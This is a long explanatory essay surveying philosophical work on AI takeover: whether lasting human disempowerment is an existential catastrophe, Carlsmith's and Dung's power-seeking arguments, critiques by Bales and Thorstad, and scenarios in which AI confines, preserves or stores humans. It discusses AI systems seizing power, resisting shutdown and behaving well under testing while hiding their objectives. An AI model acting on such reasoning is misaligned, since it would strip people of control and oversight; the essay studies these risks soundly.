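Greaves tests the idea of permanence on hypothetical cases. Two involve dictatorships, but the dictators could equally be AI systems.

Greaves considers a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it, and otherwise it will last until humanity dies out. If only a strictly permanent loss could be an existential catastrophe, this takeover would not qualify. Greaves thinks it should, because such a small chance of escape makes the takeover only slightly less bad. The best futures remain possible, but almost all the probability has moved from very good futures to very bad ones, and she concludes that such a shift can be enough for an existential catastrophe.

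In the *Secret lock-in* case, AI technology has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Most people live grimly, organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes, and their descendants may go on hoping for as long as humanity exists. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people find out about the lock-in. A lock-in can therefore be permanent even when people have good reason to hope it will end, because permanence depends on whether the regime can in fact be overthrown.

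This creates a difficulty for her formula, which measures losses with the probabilities that the evidence supports. The takeover might seem to fall short of an existential catastrophe to people who had good reason to expect a recovery, even though recovery was impossible. One solution is to treat the lock-in as part of the event and ask how bad an unbreakable takeover would be. Greaves also considers using objective chances, which follow from a true large-scale description of the world, including the dictatorship's technology, whether or not anyone can know it. On this measure, the chance of recovery is close to zero from the day of the takeover. She leans against the idea because theories at different levels, such as chemistry, psychology and social science, may give different chances, and it's unclear which level to use.

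In the last case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture. They outnumber all the people one would expect to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and things return to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, this lowers expected value as much as extinction would, even though it lasts less than two centuries. It would therefore count as an existential catastrophe under a definition that mentions only expected value.

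Greaves sees some reason to exclude the case, because it is unrealistic. In the catastrophes that people worry about, things stay worse for the whole of humanity's possible future. She therefore suggests that an author might want to add a permanence condition to the definition. The condition directs attention to the realistic cases, but makes the definition more complicated and less widely applicable. It also relies on the empirical belief that no brief event will be bad enough to matter on this scale. Someone who thought that AI systems might create vast numbers of suffering minds during a short period in power would have good reason to leave the condition out.

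Anyone who adds the condition also has to say which loss must be permanent. In one sense the sadist's victims are a permanent loss, since it will always be true that the future from the 2020s onwards went far worse than expected. In a stricter sense, which Greaves gives in a footnote, a loss is permanent only if, whichever later date we count from, a large fraction of the value from then on is missing. The victims are not a permanent loss in this sense, because no large fraction of the value after 2200 is missing. Ten million years of AI rule would not be a permanent loss either if, when it ended, people got back everything they had lost.

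### What a chance of recovery is worth

Suppose people do overthrow the regime, despite having only a 1% chance. It would be odd to say that they had suffered a permanent loss, but also odd to say that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid both by calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an existential eucatastrophe, which restores the lost expected value. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves thinks this description captures both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence available beforehand, and that its effects turned out to be much less bad than people had expected.

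How bad a takeover is depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans keep control or fully recover it, 1 if AI control lasts, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the chance of recovery is r, the expected value after a takeover is 100r + (1 − r), or 1 + 99r, so the takeover reduces expected value by 99(1 − r). With the 1% chance of escape, the loss is about 98, and a successful escape would later raise expected value from about 2 back to 100.

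The loss is greater than 90 when r is below about 9%, and greater than 50 when r is below about 49%. A takeover that people had a one-in-three chance of reversing would therefore be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50, but not if it were 90. The loss rises only from about 94 at r = 5% to 99 at r = 0, so it would be hard to justify putting those two cases in different moral categories.

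Cotton-Barratt and Ord's claim that losing the hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe is true only for some values of r, the chance of recovery. Losing hope reduces expected value from 1 + 99r to 1. If r had been 5%, expected value would fall from 5.95 to 1, an 83% loss, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. At the 50% threshold, the takeover and the loss of hope both qualify as existential catastrophes when r is between about 1% and 49%. At the 90% threshold, they can never both qualify with these numbers, because two successive losses of more than 90% would leave less than 1 of the original 100, and here 1 remains.

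These sums allow only two final outcomes, one excellent and one nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this all-or-nothing view. Different groups may divide the available resources, which could produce many futures of middling value, and the view is not robust to moral and factual uncertainty. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, which criticises Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a commenter defended a weaker version of the view, based on the intuition that most things that could become locked in and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. If that is right, most forms of lasting AI control would pass even the 90% threshold. But if middling futures are common, many more cases will depend on where the threshold is set.

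### How long is too long

The loss from disempowerment also depends on how long it lasts, so AI rule that was certain to end could still be an existential catastrophe if it ended late enough. Suppose that humanity has a billion years left, that value accrues evenly over that time, and that the years under AI control contribute nothing. Humanity would then lose 1% of the future's value after ten million years of disempowerment, half of it after 500 million years, and 90% after 900 million.

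A small chance of recovery also adds up if it recurs. If people had a 1% chance of regaining control in every million years, they would wait about 100 million years on average and lose about a tenth of the billion-year future. Somebody who lived for a century under AI rule would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it end, so it would look permanent to practically everyone. With a 0.01% chance per million years, people would probably not escape within the billion years, and the expected loss would be about 95%.

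Treating value as accruing evenly over time is a simplification. If most of it comes late, as Bostrom expects, losing ten million years near the beginning would remove less than 1% of the total. The loss also depends on what eventually ends humanity's future. If the cause is external, such as the ageing of the Sun, the years under AI rule reduce the time people have left. If the cause is something humanity does, such as inventing a dangerous technology, AI rule might delay it, and people could still have their full billion years afterwards.

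In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives if the minds there ran on computers, or more than ten trillion if they were all biological humans. But these losses are a tiny share of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. An EA Forum page similarly estimates that a decade's delay might lose a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth.

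Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a delay would put permanently out of reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies are moving beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and about three are lost every year. The table below compares Ord's estimates with the share of time lost.

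| Length of disempowerment | Share of a billion-year future lost | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 10% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | 20% |

The billion-year future assumes that humanity stays on Earth. Ord thinks that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer. Ten million years would then be only 0.001% of their future, and the loss of galaxies would matter more. His estimates assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. That model has strong support but isn't settled, and these limits may not apply if it is wrong.

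Suppose humanity could eliminate a 2% risk of extinction by accepting ten million years of AI rule that was certain to end and would reduce the future's value by 1%. Taken literally, Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and risk has the uncomfortable implication that anyone who simply maximises expected value should accept. However, the case for accepting depends on near certainty that the rule will end. A 1% chance that it would last for ever would almost double the expected loss and cancel nearly all of the net benefit. In *Secret lock-in*, people have good evidence that they will regain control and are wrong, so it's doubtful that anyone could be certain enough to accept.

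### The people who live and die in between

If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, about 10¹⁵ people would live during ten million years of AI rule, over 100,000 times the number alive today. On an impartial view, each of these lives matters as much as any other, but together they are a small share of all the lives there could be. Saying that such a period is not an existential catastrophe therefore means judging it against the whole future, and it could still involve more harm than humanity has suffered in its entire history.

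On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a version that puts the interests of existing people first. On this view, sudden extinction is bad because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life, and the lives that would never begin do not count. Preventing extinction would be very important, but would not completely dominate other concerns such as poverty and disease. A comfortable disempowerment would cut no lives short. If it outlasted everyone alive when it began, their wellbeing would be the same whether it ended after a thousand years or never, so permanence would lose most of its importance.

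Later generations may have no complaint on this view either. Bostrom notes that actions with large effects on the future change who is born. Most people born under AI rule would never have existed without it, so it could not have made them worse off.

On a person-affecting view, permanence would matter again if technology let people live for millions of years. In 2003, Bostrom argued that it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance to the breakthroughs that might let some people then alive share in the settlement of space. Those people could lose an astronomically long and good life if AI control were permanent, and they would benefit greatly if it ended soon. But a few million years of disempowerment would no longer be brief compared with their lives.

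Some objections to disempowerment do not concern the amount of value. Ord acknowledges that his method leaves out parts of morality such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. If domination wrongs each person subject to it, ten million years of it could involve 10¹⁵ wrongs, and a long free future afterwards would not lessen any of them.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, suggests another reason to care about an interruption. He sees humanity's future as a shared project in which continuity with the past matters, apart from the total or average quality of people's lives. A project that stops for ten million years may not be the same project when it resumes. According to Ord, a typical species lasts about a million years, so the beings who regained control might not be *Homo sapiens*.

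### Regaining control without regaining what was lost

The sums so far have assumed that people who regain control also regain a future worth 100, but some losses would be permanent. People could not bring back those who had died under AI rule, or recover energy the AI systems had used. Bostrom worries that competing machines might waste cosmic resources in a race to settle space. If they did, people would regain control of only the resources that were left.

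Galaxies that the AI systems had settled could also be beyond recovery. Ord's estimates for delay count only the galaxies that humanity loses by waiting. If AI systems launched spacecraft at close to the speed of light in the first years of their rule, nothing that people sent ten million years later would overtake them. An order to stop might work, but only if it reached the spacecraft and their makers had designed them to accept it. Ord also calculates that a craft that travels more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can never come back or send a signal home. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that halfway point. People could therefore regain complete control of the Earth without ever hearing from most of the civilisation that the AI systems had founded.

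The most extreme delay is about 150 billion years. By then, the expansion of space will have cut off the Milky Way's small cluster from everything else. If people regained control then, they could reach 55 of the original 20 billion galaxies.

To allow for these losses, let R be the value of the future that people recover along with their control. The expected loss from the takeover is 99 − (R − 1)r. If R is 60, the takeover passes the 90% threshold when the chance of recovery is below about 15%, instead of 9%, and the 50% threshold when that chance is below about 83%, instead of 49%. If R is less than 50, the takeover passes the 50% threshold even when people are certain to regain control. The loss would then be permanent in Greaves's stricter sense even though AI rule was temporary, because more than half of the value that could have followed would still be missing at every later date.

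## Why arguments about power-seeking AI end in disempowerment rather than extinction

All of these calculations assume that AI systems have already taken control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a leading argument that they might take control. His argument ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, without necessarily killing anyone, and he thinks this would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

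### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also have a reasonably accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people and the physical world.

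He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
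| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive.

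In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the separate premises. Raising the first two premises, that people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to do so, to 100% and keeping his other four figures gives about 10%.

Carlsmith's more recent statements are less precise and no more reassuring. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, humanity's "extinction or full-scale disempowerment", and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. After joining Anthropic, he again paired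 the two outcomes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describing scenarios in which the whole species is "killed or disempowered" because safety research did not have enough time.

### Why the fifth premise stops short of extinction

According to the argument, AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith thinks power is useful in this way almost by definition. A system that somebody switches off can't finish its task, and a system with more money or computing capacity has more ways to finish it. He cites, as a small example, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps around them.

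Carlsmith thinks a system can be misaligned without seeking power. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid might wrongly send all the electricity to one of two towns during storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system is not trying to acquire anything or to stop engineers from correcting it. He is worried about systems that do seek power because, unlike a nuclear spill, they would work against the people trying to regain control.

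People hold much of the power that a power-seeking AI could use, and they may try to interfere with it, so it has a reason to take that power from them. Whether it also has a reason to kill them depends on its motives and on the disadvantages of leaving them alive. Carlsmith notes that an AI need not hate people or want the atoms in their bodies. Killing them might be useful if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. But it might get most of its power peacefully, by selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also train away any tendency to harm people directly without removing subtler kinds of power-seeking.

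The fifth premise covers all of these cases, since extinction also leaves humans without power. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems would kill everyone in half of the futures in which they disempower humanity. The 5.4% in the table would then divide into 2.7% for extinction and 2.7% for survival without power. An argument that ended in extinction would need a further premise about what AI systems do with humans after disempowering them. Carlsmith doesn't have to predict this because his argument stops at disempowerment.

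The premise requires nearly all of humanity to lose power for good, which is why Carlsmith gave it only 40%. Civilisation can survive a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and failures on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans before humans lost control completely. The premise would also be false if people ended up sharing power with misaligned AI systems under some compromise, though Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share. The premise does not require one AI to rule the world. Many systems could compete with one another while humans are left out. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have lost out to humans although no single person or institution governs the planet.

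### Whether the disempowerment would be a catastrophe

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) follows Carlsmith in separating the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. The second claim is about value, and Carlsmith admits he had not thought about it very much. He uses a loose version of Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and assigns a 95% probability that permanent, unintentional disempowerment would meet it.

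An argument that ended in extinction would need a similar step, because Bostrom, Ord and Greaves define existential catastrophe in ways that allow for valuable AI successors. So whether people die or only lose power, the last premise depends mainly on what the AI systems would do with the future.

Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism. One is that sufficiently intelligent minds might all arrive at the same objectives because those objectives are right. He rejects this with the example of suicide chess, in which players try to lose. A system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

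Carlsmith finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Those benefits depend on how much power the other side has, so he thinks it would be unwise for people to rely on this when AI systems are much more powerful than they are. He also mentions, without estimating how likely they are, the possibilities that the systems might be conscious and happy, get what they want, or share some human values. Each of these could make the AI civilisation very valuable.

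The 95% estimate is easier to defend because it is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Under those premises, AI systems with flawed objectives have already seized power and done enormous damage, which is some evidence that they would not use the future well. The estimate therefore does not apply to a world in which people lose influence without any AI system seeking power.

Carlsmith restricts the premise to unintentional disempowerment. He does not think that humans have a deep right to rule the AI systems they build, and he allows that these systems might one day have just claims to political rights. Sharing power with them may even be the right path, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. This is a good reason to avoid losing control by accident, but a weaker reason to think that an accident would destroy value, since a happy machine civilisation would contain the same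 happiness whether or not people had meant to create it. Accidental successors are less likely to be good, because nobody chose their goals with care. Apart from that, the lack of intent makes the loss worse only if human choice is itself a large part of what makes the future valuable.

A reader who gave the sixth premise 50% instead of 95% would reduce Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the probability of permanent disempowerment would still be 5.4%.

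### Dung's argument

Leonard Dung reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. His first premise is that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. The second is that if people can build such AI, they will, because of incentives and failures to coordinate. The third is that some of this AI will be misaligned, since alignment appears to be a hard technical problem and many groups may be building such AI. The fourth is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Dung concludes that if an AI can disempower humanity and tries to, it will.

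Carlsmith multiplies probabilities to estimate a risk, whereas Dung argues that disempowerment will happen. Dung gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, so his conclusion, like Carlsmith's fifth premise, can be true whether or not anyone survives. None of his four premises concerns the value of the resulting future. He says only that the conclusion has immense moral and prudential significance, so he does not need a premise like Carlsmith's sixth.

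Dung's argument moves quickly from an AI being capable of disempowering humanity to the AI succeeding. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a system might seek power on a large scale and fail to get it. For example, it might need laboratories and factories that are hard to hide, or other AI systems might oppose it. Dung can reply that an AI in that position was never capable of disempowering humanity, but then his first premise has to account for everything that might go wrong for the AI.

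### From AI gaining power to humans losing it

Bales objects that a simpler argument, which is easy to read into this literature, uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The first premise is about the power to do things. The second is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated, but not of the power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer and grows rich from it can do more than before, and so can the patients.

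The conclusion no longer follows once the two meanings are separated. Bales adds that even if every gain in power meant a loss for someone, the losers might in principle be animals or aliens rather than humans.

Carlsmith and Dung do not make this mistake in their stated arguments. Carlsmith treats the loss of human power as a separate premise, and Dung claims directly that disempowering humanity is useful to misaligned AI. But the objection shows that supporting these premises takes more than the fact that money, energy and computers are useful. It also takes an explanation of why AI systems would get or use these resources in ways that leave people with less power.

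One explanation is that AI systems would want control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this explanation works only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. A weaker system could not control humanity, and a stronger one could do the work better itself and would face little threat from people. The zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need human workers or be threatened by rebels. If it does exist, AI that improves fairly steadily will probably pass through it, but might then lose interest in controlling people.

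Even inside the zone, AI systems might do better by trading than by using force. Countries often buy from one another what they could try to seize, because war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people could use other AI systems to help close the gap in ability. Peaceful trade could still lead to disempowerment. Critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. But anyone who expects AI systems to do the same has to explain how.

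Bales's second explanation is competition for resources, which does not require AI systems to care what people do. An AI that invents a better way of mining may increase the supply of metal for everyone, but an AI that takes land or energy from a limited stock leaves less for others. Whether it leaves enough depends largely on its goals. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One has the narrow goal of advising, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade, so it needs very little. The other has the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when. It could always use more resources, and if it were powerful enough, it might take almost everything people need to live well.

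Taken to the extreme, this explanation implies extinction. Bales cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI which neither hates nor loves people may still have a use for their atoms. Insatiable goals give the strongest reason to expect disempowerment, but they also make human survival less likely. People would survive without power only if AI systems stopped after taking most of the resources, or had some reason to spare people.

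Narrow goals offer only limited protection. Bales notes that many systems with small needs could together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field. If seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of AI systems might do it just to secure each member's modest goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about humans: most never try to build a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends on how easily it can get power as well as on its ambition, and power becomes easier for AI systems to get as they become more capable.

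Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The argument is fairly strong if, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, AI systems are far more capable than humans, have broad goals and pursue power without limit. It is much weaker if those assumptions are wrong, and Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative. He leaves the question open, though he is sceptical that AI will seek power without limit.

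### How much power AI systems would seek

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) questions whether there is good reason to expect AI systems to seek substantial power. Bales mostly assumes that they will and asks what would follow for humans.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the idea that certain subgoals are useful for most final goals. Thorstad thinks that it conflates claims of very different strength. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. And an agent that does pursue power may want only a little, as most people want a salary but not control of the world. The argument for existential risk needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit,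 the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically if they succeeded. Dung's fourth premise is the kind of inference Thorstad questions, because it predicts that AI will try to disempower humanity on the grounds that doing so would be useful to it.

Misalignment alone does not imply that an AI would disempower humans, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To pose a risk of disempowerment, an AI would have to place far too little value on avoiding it, or so much value on another goal that this goal took priority.

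Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme flaws in capable systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old worry that a powerful AI would follow its instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous. It is weaker evidence of what a capable agent would do once deployed because, as Carlsmith had already pointed out, a strategically aware system would know how people want it to behave during tests, whatever its real objectives.

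Other researchers have tried to establish power-seeking mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which several later theorems extend. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the agent's power in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values future rewards, V* is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is an average over the rewards the states might have. Power is therefore the ability to do well in the future, whatever turns out to be rewarding. Turner and colleagues prove that a state offering more options gives the agent at least as much power as one offering fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

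Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among the shutdown state and the two places in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so the agent enters the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues infer from results like this that such agents would tend to resist being switched off, and they conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

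Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, since an agent might keep its options open without wanting to control anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even remove some of the agent's options, because it might have fewer others to interact with.

He also suggests that engineers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland had ten states and the room still had two, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning, we should expect the agent to go there and stay. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and ignore how many there are,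 in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

Thorstad's remaining challenge applies to any argument that treats an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random. There are more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but a person who would help her is not therefore close to robbing her, because upbringing and moral learning shaped that person's values. Training similarly selects an AI's goals, though imperfectly, so we learn little about those goals by counting the ones it might have had.

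This is a serious problem for the theorems, but Carlsmith's case does not depend on them. He mentions an earlier paper by Turner and colleagues only in a footnote, and he calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim that might turn out false. His fifth premise is about the combined effect of power-seeking by many systems, so no single AI has to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim than this premise if it applies to each agent separately.

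Neither side can settle the matter by reasoning about goals in general. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the dispute depends on whether power would serve the goals future systems actually have, and that Gallow's sceptical results also assume randomly chosen desires. They advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals training is likely to produce.

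If those goals are flawed, they might still weigh strongly against killing people but give much too little weight to whether people keep their power. Developers have obvious reasons to train AI systems not to kill people, and killing is comparatively easy to recognise. Gaining influence is harder to separate from being useful, because a system that runs a company or a power grid well gains influence by doing its job.

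## How disempowered humans might live, from neglect to confinement

AI systems that refused to kill people but cared little about human power would leave survivors. Neither Carlsmith nor Dung tries to describe how those survivors would live. People might govern the Earth undisturbed while machines settled the galaxy, or exist only as stored data. The table below applies Bales's three kinds of disempowerment to the main possibilities.

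| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ignores people and leaves the Earth alone | Only as an unused ability | None, if the Earth stays habitable | Everywhere beyond the Earth |
| AI preserves people as a species | Yes | Partial | Complete |
| People live in comfortable dependence | Yes, though AI may rarely use its power | Slight while supplies last | Complete |
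| People are free apart from banned technologies and space travel | Over a few activities | Slight | Everywhere beyond the Earth |
| AI watches and confines people | Constant | Slight to severe | Complete |
| AI stores people as data | Total | Total until revival | Complete |

### From neglect to storage

AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they cared slightly about human autonomy. Bales also describes a purely selfish motive. The Earth's resources might not be worth the retaliation if people had sufficiently destructive weapons and could still fire them after an attack. People could then live at least as well as they do now. Indifference alone would protect them much less, because AI systems may want things that people need. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun to collect its energy.

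Preservation requires more attention from the AI. People guard reserves for giant pandas and breed them in captivity, but the pandas have no influence over this. An AI might preserve humanity out of a similar fondness. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might do so as a hedge. The people in such a reserve could be safe and well fed, but the AI might decide where they lived and how many children they had. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might keep an edited version of humanity that it found more agreeable, just as even people who love nature might remove deadly mosquitoes and agonising parasites from it.

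In comfortable dependence, AI systems provide for people as individuals, as they do for the ten billion. The provider could be an AI that rules for people's benefit, or one that cares about them only slightly but needs few of its resources to keep them. Vladimir Nesov forecasts something like the second case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. People might be healthier and richer than anyone alive today. But they would be unable to feed themselves if the AI systems stopped supplying them, so they could build good lives only while the systems remained willing to support them.

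An AI guarding against rivals could leave people free in most respects and forbid only what might threaten it. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a survey on the EA Forum, includes a future in which AI takes control without bloodshed, uses a light touch to prevent people from building competing AI or settling space, and rapidly improves human welfare. People in this future could still run their own towns, schools and courts. The ban on rival AI might restrict more than AI development, because enforcing it could mean controlling who owns powerful computers.

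The survey also describes a surveillance state that enforces the same two bans while welfare again rises rapidly. People under surveillance could therefore live comfortably, but Bales explains why control might become much harsher. An AI with a broad, unlimited goal could see even minor human interference as a threat because any interference would slightly reduce what the AI achieved. It might respond by repressing people, and might also extract as much work from them as it could. The most extreme futures in this range involve mass suffering.

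Finally, an AI might store people by freezing their bodies or scanning their brains, and revive them when convenient. One possibility in the survey is that AI freezes everyone while its industry overheats the Earth, then thaws them once the planet has recovered. In an online debate collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Stored people have no welfare until somebody revives them, and their welfare then depends on what the reviver wants.

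Soares thinks most people would regard it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts turning a person into software as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Nesov mentions a method that would take even fewer resources, in which everyone now alive would die and the AI would keep only genetic data and cultural records, to rebuild humanity later.

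### What makes AI control tighter or looser

Whether disempowered humans are confined or neglected depends largely on whether AI systems gain anything from controlling them. AI systems gain from control only in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where they can overpower people but still need human labour or fear human resistance. More powerful systems would have no reason to force people to work or to imprison them.

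Harsh control might therefore be temporary. In a note, Bales suggests that a system could disempower people while it passed through the zone and then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. It is hard to predict how long this would take. A system might be able to seize power but still need people for some kinds of work it did poorly. If there were many AI systems, some might stay in the zone after others had left it. Even then, the most capable systems might decide what happened to people, or the weaker ones might use AI labour instead of human labour.

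An AI that no longer needed human workers might still have reason to fear people. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if its makers were not. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor clever opponents trying to evade it. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with human bodies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in the same discussion that a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If that is right, a more capable AI could replace close confinement with a few bans, but it would still have a reason to keep the bans.

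An AI that no longer needed people would not necessarily treat them better. Bales notes that it would have one less reason not to harm them, and that it might change the world in ways that endangered them. People would not regain influence over civilisation either. The AI would have stopped giving them orders because they no longer mattered to its plans, so domination could ease just as disenfranchisement became complete.

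Even inside the zone, AI systems might prefer trade to force, as countries often do. Trade can also make a later attack less attractive, because a war would interrupt it. Bales cites economic research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. By analogy, trade might protect people best if there were only one advanced AI. But if there were several, people could ally with some against others, so it isn't clear which world would be safer.

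*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mathematically models a misaligned AI's choice between trading with people and stealing from them. The AI wants to acquire things, but it cooperates as long as people can credibly punish it for stealing. In the model, people's welfare falls as they lose first the ability to punish the AI and then the ability to get away from it. They still have some bargaining power because they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave the AI with nothing worth taking.

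That threat works only if the AI wants what people produce. An AI above the Goldilocks zone might prefer to use people's land and energy itself. The law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but, as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), it does not guarantee that a worker's output will cover the cost of keeping the worker alive. When cars replaced horses, it was not always profitable to keep buying hay for the horses. People whose work was worth less than their food would have to rely on the AI's regard for them.

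### Whether AI would spare humanity at all

A superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the Earth. The planet intercepts just under half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that much energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Some people conclude from the size of the solar system that a superintelligence would leave humanity alone.

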